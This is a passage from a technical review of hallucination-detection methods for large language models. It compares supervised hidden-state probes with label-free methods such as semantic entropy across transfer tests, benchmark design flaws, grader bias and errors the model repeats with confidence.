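| Logits Lens with LaaB | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT (no training) | 70.1 | 70.1 |

The better supervised detectors beat SelfCheckGPT by two to five points on familiar datasets, but all of them fall behind it on new ones. SAPLMA with LaaB trails by only 1.1 points, and it still leads on TriviaQA.

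That last gap is too small to show which method is better, because the comparison favours SelfCheckGPT. F1 requires a cut-off between "right" and "wrong", and Mi and colleagues chose SelfCheckGPT's cut-off using marked answers from the dataset they were about to test. A fair comparison would take the cut-off from the other three datasets, and SelfCheckGPT would presumably have scored lower.

Scores fell most on MMLU, whose multiple-choice exams differ from the other datasets in format as well as subject. SAPLMA scored 70.0 when trained on MMLU. Without MMLU training it scored 56.2, and SelfCheckGPT scored 59.8, so neither was a good substitute for training on MMLU labels.

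Deng and colleagues ran a larger version of the same test, training on six benchmarks and testing on a seventh. The benchmarks included code and the use of software tools as well as factual questions and mathematics. Their main detector, CHORD, is supervised and designed mainly to work across models. Its average AUROC on a new benchmark was 0.780. The label-free InterrogateLLM scored 0.715, and four ordinary trained detectors scored between 0.637 and 0.680.

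Those four were SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes, a method based on the average hidden states of true and false answers, and a method that uses patterns of attention. Their scores all lie within 4.3 points of one another, so the entropy probes can't have beaten SAPLMA by more than that. In the tests by Kossen and colleagues, entropy probes beat accuracy probes by an average of 7.4 points. The two studies differ in many ways, but the result would be expected if varied training data removes part of the entropy probes' advantage.

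Researchers have also tried to improve transfer by restricting the inputs to a supervised probe. Chen, Fan and colleagues (*HalluSAE*, 2026) convert Gemma-2-9B's hidden states into 131,072 features, most of them zero for any given text, and give the probe only the 100 that contribute most to wrong answers. They report better results than existing detectors on HaluEval and, as a test on new data, on TriviaQA. This evidence is promising but limited, since it covers only one model and one new dataset.

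### Moving pseudo-label probes to new subjects

Srey and colleagues ran a similar test on IRIS, which trains a probe on the model's stated confidence. They took two subjects from each of three collections, trained a probe on each of the six subjects, and tested it on the other five. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points compared with training on the test subject. The individual changes ranged from a fall of 10.5 points to a rise of 6.0.

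The percentages imply test sets of only 105 and 166 statements, so the largest fall is a difference of eleven statements and the largest rise a difference of ten.

A small average drop in performance on new data doesn't show that the probe is worth using there. The table compares IRIS with asking Llama-3.1-8B, without any probe, to reason about each statement and give a verdict. "Falcon" and "GPT-J" refer to text written by those two models.

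| Test subject | IRIS, same subject | IRIS, average from other subjects | Asking the model to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 80.2% | 75.1% | 80.7% |
| Cities | 93.8% | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| Biomedicine | 59.6% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| Education | 64.0% | 63.5% | 61.3% |
| Falcon | 67.6% | 61.7% | 62.6% |
| GPT-J | 69.6% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| Average | 72.5% | 69.4% | 70.3% |

On subjects it was not trained on, the probe does slightly worse on average than the model's own verdict, which needs no training data. The verdict figures seem to cover each whole collection rather than only the probe's test statements, so differences of about a point mean little. Still, the probe seems to do better than the verdict only when it is trained on statements from the same subject.

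IRIS can be trained on a small number of statements, and the model can write them itself. Srey and colleagues also had the model write 32 true and false statements in the style of HELM, and trained IRIS on those. Its accuracy on the True-False collection averaged 86.3%, compared with 84.6% when they trained it on 32 statements from True-False itself. Both figures are again below the 87.5% from asking the model to reason.

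The transfer test didn't include a supervised probe, so these results don't show whether the 3.1-point loss is smaller than a supervised probe's would be.

ARS learns a map that reshapes hidden states so that stable answers lie close together. Zhang and colleagues trained the map on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and then applied it to TriviaQA, where it reached an AUROC of 0.878. When they trained it on TriviaQA instead, the AUROC was 0.916. They describe the first figure as approaching the second.

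A more useful baseline is a probe with no map, which scored 0.866 on TriviaQA. The map learned from TriviaQA raised that score by 5.0 points and the map learned from GSM8K raised it by only 1.2, to 0.878, so about three-quarters of the benefit disappeared. This comparison assumes that the supervised probe on top of the map was trained on TriviaQA's labels in both cases. The paper suggests this, since it mentions moving only the map. If the probe was also trained on GSM8K, 0.878 would be an excellent result, but for a supervised detector.

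### Medicine and other languages

Medicine is the only high-stakes field with separate results in these tests. When Kossen and colleagues tested their Llama-2-7B probes on new datasets, the entropy probes' lead was particularly large on BioASQ's biomedical questions.

This lead is encouraging, but part of it may come from a probe recognising BioASQ's many yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets half of these right, while the model got only 43% of BioASQ right overall. A probe would therefore score higher by predicting that the model will answer yes-or-no questions correctly, even if it detected nothing about the model's knowledge of medicine.

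The biomedical results for IRIS are weak evidence that its probes transfer between subjects. Probes trained on other subjects scored about a point higher on average than the one trained on biomedicine, but that probe and SAPLMA both scored exactly 59.64%. As with the identical scores on HaluEval2's open-domain questions, the most likely explanation is that both gave every statement the same label. If so, the probes from other subjects did only slightly better on average than labelling every statement the same way.

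On the same biomedical statements, the supervised probe that reads the model's verification reached 72.9%. The hidden states evidently contained information about which statements were true, and labels from the right field made it detectable.

The closest evidence on new languages is the five-language test by Datta and colleagues, where detectors held up fairly well. But the supervised classifier that beat the sampling methods was trained on labelled answers in the language it was tested on, so it is unclear how well a probe trained on English answers would work in Urdu.

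### New models

Detecting hallucinations from hidden states is harder when the model changes. Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on one model and tested them on two others. All three models had about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same length, so the probes could run on each without any conversion. The probes worked well on the model they were trained on but hardly better than chance on the other two.

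One of the three was the semantic entropy probe. Training it on uncertainty instead of correctness did not reduce the effect of the mismatch between different models' hidden states.

Label-free training makes it easier to retrain a detector for a new model, because nobody has to mark the new model's answers as right or wrong. An accuracy probe needs those labels. An automatic grader can supply them easily if the questions come with an answer key, but people probably have to check the answers to real users' questions.

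CHORD tries to avoid retraining altogether. Instead of looking for a fixed direction in the hidden states, it looks at how different parts of them relate to one another:

1. It stretches every hidden state to a common length by spaced-out copying, filling the gaps with zeros. If a state has d numbers and the common length is D, number k goes to position ⌊(k − 1)D/d⌋ + 1. With d = 4 and D = 6, the numbers go to positions 1, 2, 4 and 5.
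2. It cuts each stretched state into blocks. Each block, from each chosen layer and token, becomes a node in a network.
3. It describes every pair of nodes by how far apart they are in layer, token and block, and by how similar their contents are.
4. A small neural network combines the nodes using these descriptions and outputs the probability that the answer is true.

The training procedure also simulates use on a new model. At each step, it sets aside one of the training models and favours changes to the detector that also improve results on that model.

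Deng and colleagues first checked whether relations really are more alike across models than raw hidden states. For each answer, they found the ten answers with the most similar features in one model, did the same in another model, and counted how many appeared in both lists. With raw hidden states, the overlap was between 3% and 11%. With simple measures of the distance between tokens, it was between 17% and 30%. (Random lists would overlap by about 0.2%.)

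The main test used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The researchers trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. The table gives AUROC averaged over all models and benchmarks, next to the results for new benchmarks.

| Detector | Uses correctness labels? | New benchmark, same model | New model family, same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | Yes | 0.780 | 0.804 |
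| InterrogateLLM | No | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | Three do; entropy probes don't | 0.637–0.680 | 0.498–0.518 |

InterrogateLLM scores the same in both columns because it has no training set to change. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.70 in the test on new model families, also far above the ordinary trained detectors. For a new model, then, it matters much more that a detector has no fitted weights than that it needs no labels.

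CHORD outperformed every other detector on all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, which is strong evidence that labels do not necessarily make a detector brittle. Its lead over InterrogateLLM was largest on software tool use (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on Python programs (0.734 against 0.694).

The lead depends on the detector's special design. Without the network that combines the nodes, the average fell to 0.708, slightly below InterrogateLLM. With ordinary training instead of the procedure that sets a model aside, the average was 0.727. So a supervised detector can work on a model it has not seen, but training an ordinary detector on more models probably won't be enough.

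Some of CHORD's success may come from recognising difficult questions. In the new-model test, it trained on other models' answers to the same seven benchmarks, so it could have learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that general question difficulty explained much of their own predictor's success. CHORD's lower score on new benchmarks fits this explanation, although the training data also differed in other ways.

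The marking rules may also have helped the trained detector. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if the model openly declined to answer. A trained detector can learn to recognise such refusals, but InterrogateLLM might flag them because "I don't know" gives no clue to what the question was. The size of this effect depends on how often the models declined.

Neither column tests a new model and new questions together. A company would face both if it replaced its model and then offered it to a new group of customers, and Deng and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence for that case.

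### Label-free methods on reasoning models

A method with no training set can still do worse on a new kind of model. In the *Nature* tests, semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models all answered directly in one sentence.

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. On four datasets of factual questions and mathematics, semantic entropy averaged 0.63 with Qwen3-8B and 0.53 with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.50 with the second model, no better than chance. A detector called TSV, which learns from labelled answers in each dataset, averaged 0.78 and 0.74 on the same two models.

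These results are much worse than those in *Nature*, but the type of model may not be the only cause. Deng and colleagues also ran semantic entropy with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.71, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.58. The gap was similar for perplexity, at 0.68 against 0.53. The two groups used the same model and dataset, so the difference must come from how they ran the model, sampled the answers or graded them. Having the model reason before it answered may explain the gap.

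Two runs of one method differ by 13 points, which is more than most of the transfer effects in this section. Comparisons within a study, such as the one between entropy probes and accuracy probes, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The models tested are also much weaker than the strongest current ones. All eight models in the study by Deng and colleagues are open, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so the evidence on probes will probably continue to come from smaller models.

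### The results side by side

| What changed | Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Semantic entropy and a supervised regression | Semantic entropy ahead on both familiar and new data; averages of 0.790 and 0.687 |
| Questions | Kossen and colleagues | Entropy probes and accuracy probes, each trained on one dataset | Entropy probes' average lead grows from 0.3 to 7.4 AUROC points |
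| Questions | Mi and colleagues | SAPLMA with LaaB and SelfCheckGPT | Macro F1 of 75.2 and 70.1 on familiar data, 69.0 and 70.1 on new data |
| Questions | Deng and colleagues | CHORD, InterrogateLLM and four ordinary trained detectors | AUROC of 0.780, 0.715 and 0.637–0.680 |
| Subject or source of the text | Srey and colleagues | IRIS trained on another subject and on the test subject | Average loss of 3.1 points of accuracy; no supervised probe for comparison |
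| Training data for the ARS map | Zhang and colleagues | Maps from GSM8K and TriviaQA, tested on TriviaQA | AUROC of 0.878 and 0.916, compared with 0.866 for a probe without a map |
| Model family | Deng and colleagues | CHORD, InterrogateLLM and four ordinary trained detectors | AUROC of 0.804, 0.715 and 0.498–0.518 |
| Type of model | Zhang and colleagues | Semantic entropy on two reasoning models | Average AUROC of 0.63 and 0.53 |

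## How benchmark construction distorts the comparison

A detector's score also depends on how researchers built the benchmark. Some benchmarks contain easy clues to which answers are wrong. Others contain answers that the model under study never wrote, or mark correct answers as wrong for being too long. Any of these faults can favour one kind of detector over another.

### When one task contains most of the errors

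*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's request. It contains 17,790 answers from six models, in which human annotators marked any text that the supplied material did not support. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles, and described businesses from structured JSON records, a task known as data-to-text. About 69% of the data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 28% to 31% for the other two tasks.

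Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every answer from the data-to-text task as hallucinated, and no others, without using the answer's text. On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.714 for semantic entropy probes and 0.704 for SAPLMA, the supervised probe.

Simple counting explains the rule's success. RAGTruth's test set has 150 answers per task from each model. The study's precision figures imply that hallucinations appeared in 123 of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers, 52 of its answers to questions and 51 of its summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 wrong answers (54%) and 27 of the 224 right ones (12%). For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts,

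AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

which here is (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2, or 0.712.

ReDeEP, a detector designed for answers based on documents, had the best published score on this test set, 0.746. It looks for signs that the model is relying on memory instead of the documents: little attention to the documents, and large changes to the hidden state in the parts of the network that researchers think store facts. The table gives AUROC by task for one version of ReDeEP and three other detectors.

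| Detector | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA (the study's own run) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on one layer | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every detector scores higher on the combined tasks than on any single task. This can happen because AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, and 73% of those pairs come from two different tasks. ReDeEP's overall score breaks down into about 0.55 for pairs from the same task and 0.80 for pairs from different tasks, so most of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations comes from distinguishing between tasks.

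Probes can easily do the same. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last layer to recognise JSON prompts, and it made no mistakes. Niu and colleagues reported their results separately for each task, so the benchmark itself isn't to blame. The plain logistic regression scored above chance within every task, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about hallucinations.

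RAGTruth also includes hallucinations that repeated sampling is unlikely to reveal, because a model could easily repeat them every time. When a field in a business record was empty, some models treated this as a "no", and the annotators marked the resulting statement as a hallucination. They also marked true facts that the supplied material didn't mention.

### What the Samsung transfer tests measured

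Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth against SQuAD, this time with the passages included. For Llama-2-7B, the five detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers concluded that such detectors don't currently generalise to new data.

The test was hard because several things changed at once. People had labelled the RAGTruth answers, whereas a language model graded the SQuAD answers against an answer key. RAGTruth answers average 131 words, while SQuAD questions usually need only a few. The researchers had also chosen each detector's layer or settings by its score on all the RAGTruth tasks together, which favours detectors that recognise JSON, a skill that is useless on SQuAD.

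The way the study calculated some scores may make the failure look worse than it was. For three of the five detectors, the published AUROCs closely match what the formula above gives for yes-or-no verdicts. Under that formula, a detector that flags every answer scores exactly 0.5, however well its risk scores rank the answers. One of the three flagged every answer in several tests between RAGTruth tasks. Its threshold clearly failed in those tests, but its risk scores may still have ranked the answers well. SAPLMA and ReDeEP don't show this match with the formula, though, and they scored only 0.55 and 0.52 on SQuAD.

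ReDeEP's results on Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, are more relevant to label-free detection. Dubanowska and colleagues describe ReDeEP as unsupervised, but it has settings that someone must tune for each dataset. The table gives its AUROC with Llama-3-8B.

| Tested on | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Dolly | 0.50 | 0.62 |

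With settings tuned on RAGTruth, ReDeEP was no better than guessing on Dolly. Using settings tuned on Dolly lowered its RAGTruth score by only three points, perhaps because differences between tasks keep scores on RAGTruth high even when the settings are poor. A detector can therefore fail on new data because of a few tuned settings, even if none of its weights were trained on labelled answers.

These transfer tests are evidence against several detectors that use a model's internals. They don't show whether sampling would have failed too, because none of them included semantic entropy calculated from sampled answers or the probes that predict it.

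### Clues in the wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 22 detection methods, six datasets and 12 open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with every method, and the other models were tested with just a few.

A detector might succeed by noticing how wrong answers are worded. For example, *HaluEval* (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers and then kept the difficult ones. Answers written to order may differ in style from the correct ones, and a probe could learn that difference.

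Hussain and Kantarcioglu added a control that uses no model. It represents each answer by its words, gives rare words more weight, and measures the similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer. The control's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

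The published formula for this control compares a question's wrong answer with its right one, so it gives both answers the same score and can't separate them. If the researchers actually compared each answer with the right one, the control would be fair only if the detectors also had the right answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the detectors did, because the prompts for these four datasets contained both answers.

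A second experiment gives clearer evidence. It tested DRIFT, the researchers' own supervised probe, which measures how hidden states change between four layers. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on the original HaluEval answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions, so most of the probe's apparent success came from how the benchmark was built.

The clue in the wording can explain why a few detectors scored very high, but not why so many scored low. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, and most of the label-free methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58.

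### Checking PARALLAX against itself

Hussain and Kantarcioglu rely mainly on RAGTruth and HaluBench, which they say do not have this problem. HaluBench contains questions, supporting texts and answers from several fields, including medicine and finance. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (supervised) | 0.91 | 0.47 |
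| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance (probe on ten sampled answers) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe (existing method) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| MIND | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.77 | not applicable |

On HaluBench, the two supervised probes score far higher than the label-free methods, most of which score between 0.50 and 0.68. The supervised probes also lead on average across the 12 models, with SAPLMA and DRIFT both at 0.88 and SelfCheckGPT at 0.56.

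The paper's RAGTruth results are inconsistent. The text says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the main results give 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another probe. Activation variance is a trained probe whose input is how much the hidden states differ across ten sampled answers. If 0.78 is correct, the best detector on RAGTruth uses variation between samples, which is also the basis of semantic entropy. The researchers' extra statistical checks cover only scores above 0.85, so they don't show which figures are correct.

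The text-similarity control also has two scores on HaluBench. It scores 0.77 in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram, where the researchers cite the lower score as evidence that the benchmark's wording contains no clues. The margin reported for DRIFT (0.144 above the control) matches the higher score. If 0.77 is correct, HaluBench has a stronger wording clue than the medical dataset, which the researchers exclude from their conclusions because of its clue.

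Other figures are inconsistent too. DRIFT scores 0.55 on the medical dataset in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them. Its score after training and testing on HaluBench is 0.915 in one place and 0.804 in another. Small differences between methods in this paper are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Some of the methods also differ from the originals. The version of MIND tested learns from entropy instead of from names in Wikipedia, and the method labelled IRIS just asks a simple true-or-false question, without the trained probe. Both rows labelled as semantic entropy show results for probes that predict it. The method that did best in the *Nature* experiments is missing, as it is in the Samsung study.

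### Who wrote the answers?

An uncertainty score is most useful for checking the answers of the model it comes from. The papers that introduced HaluBench and RAGTruth show that other writers produced the answers in those datasets, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe both as datasets in which the model being scored answers freely.

In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) built HaluBench from six existing sources. For four of them, they took the correct answers from the source datasets and had GPT-4o change those answers slightly to make wrong ones. Ten thousand of the roughly 15,000 examples came from HaluEval, a benchmark that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject and on which the text-similarity control scored 0.98.

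HaluBench is a poor test of uncertainty because, in its four altered sources, Ravi and colleagues chose at random which questions would get a wrong answer, so easy questions were as likely to get one as hard questions. On such data, any score that depends only on the question, such as semantic entropy or EigenScore, should have an AUROC of about 0.5, as EigenScore did, however well it measures what the model knows.

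A supervised probe avoids this problem because it reads the provided answer and can learn what altered text looks like, or whether the text contradicts the supporting passage. But the random choice of wrong answers doesn't explain every label-free method's poor result. SelfCheckGPT and P(True) also assess the provided answer, so they could have detected GPT-4o's changes, but they did only slightly better than chance.

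RAGTruth has a similar mismatch. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. The human labels apply only to those answers, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably run on them instead of generating its own. Suppose Llama-2-7B misread a passage and gave a shop's opening year as 1997, while Llama-3.3-70B would correctly answer 1998 every time. The entropy of Llama-3.3-70B's answers would be zero, so a detector based on it would miss Llama-2-7B's mistake.

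Belikova and Rykov make the same distinction in their study of benchmarks. Uncertainty scores generally need the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, whereas some detectors based on hidden states (probes) can use a different model. Benchmarks whose answers were not written by the model being tested therefore tend to favour probes, including supervised ones.

The Samsung study largely avoids this problem. RAGTruth includes Llama-2-7B's own answers, and according to *LUMINA* (2025), other researchers later added annotated answers from Llama-3-8B. Kossen and colleagues' comparison of entropy probes and accuracy probes also avoids it, because each model answered the questions itself. They reported results separately for each dataset, so differences in error rates between datasets couldn't inflate the scores.

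In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but only 0.31 to 0.59 after training on the other four datasets. The borrowed material may also explain this gap, since training on HaluEval probably exposed DRIFT to text like HaluBench's. DRIFT was the only method in these transfer tests, so we can't tell from them whether a label-free method's score would have dropped less.

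### Answer length and automatic grading

Even if a model writes its own answers, someone has to decide which are correct. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, a score developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by that of the reference. ROUGE-L usually combines the two into an F1 score, and studies commonly mark an answer as wrong if its score is below 0.3.

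Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word long, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.29, and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "Montreal Canadiens" and the model answers "Montreal Maroons", the F1 score is 0.5 and the rule marks a wrong answer as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with human judgment on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to Google queries. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong really were wrong, compared with 74% for a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included cases where the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on ordinary answers.

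The choice of grader also changed which detector came out ahead. The table gives average AUROC over three question sets.

| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, judge | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models when answers are graded with ROUGE-L, but loses on both when they are graded by the judge. This matters for EigenScore's original results because Chen and colleagues graded answers by word overlap and embedding similarity.

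The largest fall in the paper was for perplexity on Google queries with Mistral-7B, where AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. This is described as a 45.9% fall, which is the drop divided by the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the starting figure. Semantic entropy was among the most stable methods.

Answer length explains much of the disagreement. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong. A detector that gives long answers high risk scores therefore matches ROUGE-L's mistakes. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which left the facts unchanged, raised AUROC on the Google queries from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

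Santilli and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they make AUROC less accurate but don't favour any method. Suppose a share a of the answers graded wrong are really right, and a share b of those graded right are really wrong. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 10%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the detectors' ranking stays the same.

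Grading mistakes do more harm when they depend on answer length. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, half are long, and length has nothing to do with correctness. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader rejects every wrong answer but also rejects the long right ones. All the answers it accepts are short, while two-thirds of those it rejects are long. The detector's measured AUROC rises to 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 0.83.

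A supervised detector can also benefit from the grader's mistakes, because they appear in its training labels. It can learn to predict them and score well on test answers graded by the same method. It loses that advantage on a dataset with a different grader, so some of the drop in scores on transfer tests may come from a change of grader rather than a change of subject.

Answer length can still be a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, even with the language-model judge. Semantic entropy was only slightly better, at 0.77 and 0.73. The result depends on the setting, since Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under such judges. One possible reason for the difference is that *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer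 than a name or a date.

Both papers recommend language-model judges, but these can also share a bias with a detector. If the same model grades the answers and helps compute the risk scores, its mistakes may affect both the grades and the scores. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

### Detectors that learn how often to expect errors

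A trained detector also learns how common errors were in its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven methods on 6,461 examples from six datasets, covering question answering, biographies, summaries, translations and data-to-text generation. The methods had to mark the hallucinated words or sentences, not just flag the whole answer.

The share of hallucinated words varies greatly between datasets. It averages 3% in RAGTruth's summaries and 47% in an older set of summaries written mostly before modern language models. The table gives F1 scores for marking hallucinated text in three sets of summaries.

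| Detector | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Older summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth was biased towards predicting few errors and marked too little text as hallucinated on other data. The PsiloQA detector had the opposite bias because 96% of its training examples contained a hallucination, so it marked too much text wherever errors were rare.

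GPT-5-mini received instructions but no training on labelled answers, and its results varied least across the six tasks. It is label-free in that sense, but unlike semantic entropy, it checks the answer against the source or retrieved evidence to find unsupported text. Huang and Lane didn't test any methods that sample several answers or read hidden states.

F1 exaggerates this kind of failure compared with AUROC. Marking every word as hallucinated gives an F1 of 0.64 on a dataset where 47% of the words are hallucinated, but 0.06 where 3% are. A detector tuned to the wrong hallucination rate might still rank the words well and need only a new threshold. Mi and colleagues also used F1, so a new threshold might recover some of the performance losses they measured for supervised methods.

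The overall ranking in *SHAM-Bench* also depends on its mix of examples. RAGTruth supplies about 41% of them, which helps detectors trained on it. Some labels are probably wrong. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 passages labelled as hallucinated. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these misses, and it attributed 64% to mistakes by the human annotators. No human checked that classification, so the true share is uncertain.

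### Controls for a fair test

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) set out the properties that a good benchmark should have and found that no existing one had them all. *OpenHalDet* solves part of the problem by running sampling, probability and hidden-state methods under one protocol for generating, labelling and scoring answers. To compare how well supervised and label-free detectors transfer, a test would also need these controls:

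1. **Original answers.** The model under study should write every answer, and the sampled answers should come from the same model and prompt.
2. **Matched methods.** The test should include sampled semantic entropy, an entropy probe and an accuracy probe. The two probes should have the same inputs and number of training examples.
3. **Simple baselines.** Researchers should report how well the task, the answer's length and its wording predict errors on their own. A direct question to a language model belongs here too, since *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found this competitive with specialised detectors.
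4. **Separate results.** Each task needs its own AUROC. If a study also gives a combined score, it should compare only answers from the same task.
5. **An independent grader.** The judge should be a different model from any used in the detectors. People should check a sample of its decisions on every dataset, including both long and short answers.
6. **Fixed settings.** Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning each method on one dataset and testing it on another, even if the method is unsupervised.
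7. **One change at a time.** A new subject should first appear with the same answer format, grader and error rate. Researchers can match error rates by sampling right and wrong answers in fixed proportions, then restore the natural rate to test the threshold.
8. **Enough answers.** With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 either way. With 500 of each, the margin is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a seven-point difference between two kinds of probe.

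## Errors the model repeats with confidence

If a large language model (LLM) gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten identical right answers. Drawing more samples doesn't help much, because the eleventh answer will most likely match the first ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

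Repeated errors can push a detector's AUROC below 0.5. These errors get the lowest possible risk score, so they tie with right answers that are the same in every sample and rank below right answers that vary. If 70% of a model's right answers have zero entropy and each tie counts as half a win, the AUROC for repeated errors is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35.

### How the mix of errors changes the score

AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the score on a mixed dataset is a weighted average of the scores for each kind of error. The illustrative numbers below assume an AUROC of 0.90 for errors that vary and 0.50 for errors that repeat, with the same detector and the same right answers in every row.

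| Errors that vary | Errors that repeat | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.58 |

A detector could move from the top row to the bottom row when the data changes from obscure trivia to popular myths, even if it has no fitted weights that could fail on the new data.

Switching to a better model could also lower the detector's AUROC. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the illustrative example, if a larger model cut the varying errors from 80 to 20 but still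 made the 20 repeated ones, the AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.70 even though the model made 60 fewer errors.

The assumed scores are close to what Tan and colleagues measured. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated.

The count of repeated errors depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21% at temperature 1 and 83% at 0.5. Some of the "self-consistent" errors would therefore vary at temperature 1, which the *Nature* experiments used.

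### How common repeated errors are

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that 10% to 40% of hallucinations had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

This range covers only one kind of hallucination. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again in a distracting setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. They left out cases where the model had apparently learned the wrong answer, which include the popular misconceptions that most worry users. Some of the errors they counted as "certain" were also not very certain. For one Mistral model, the threshold was a probability of 0.5 for the answer's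 first token, and an answer at that threshold would often change if someone asked again. *HACK* (2025) uses the same distinction, sorting hallucinations by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge.

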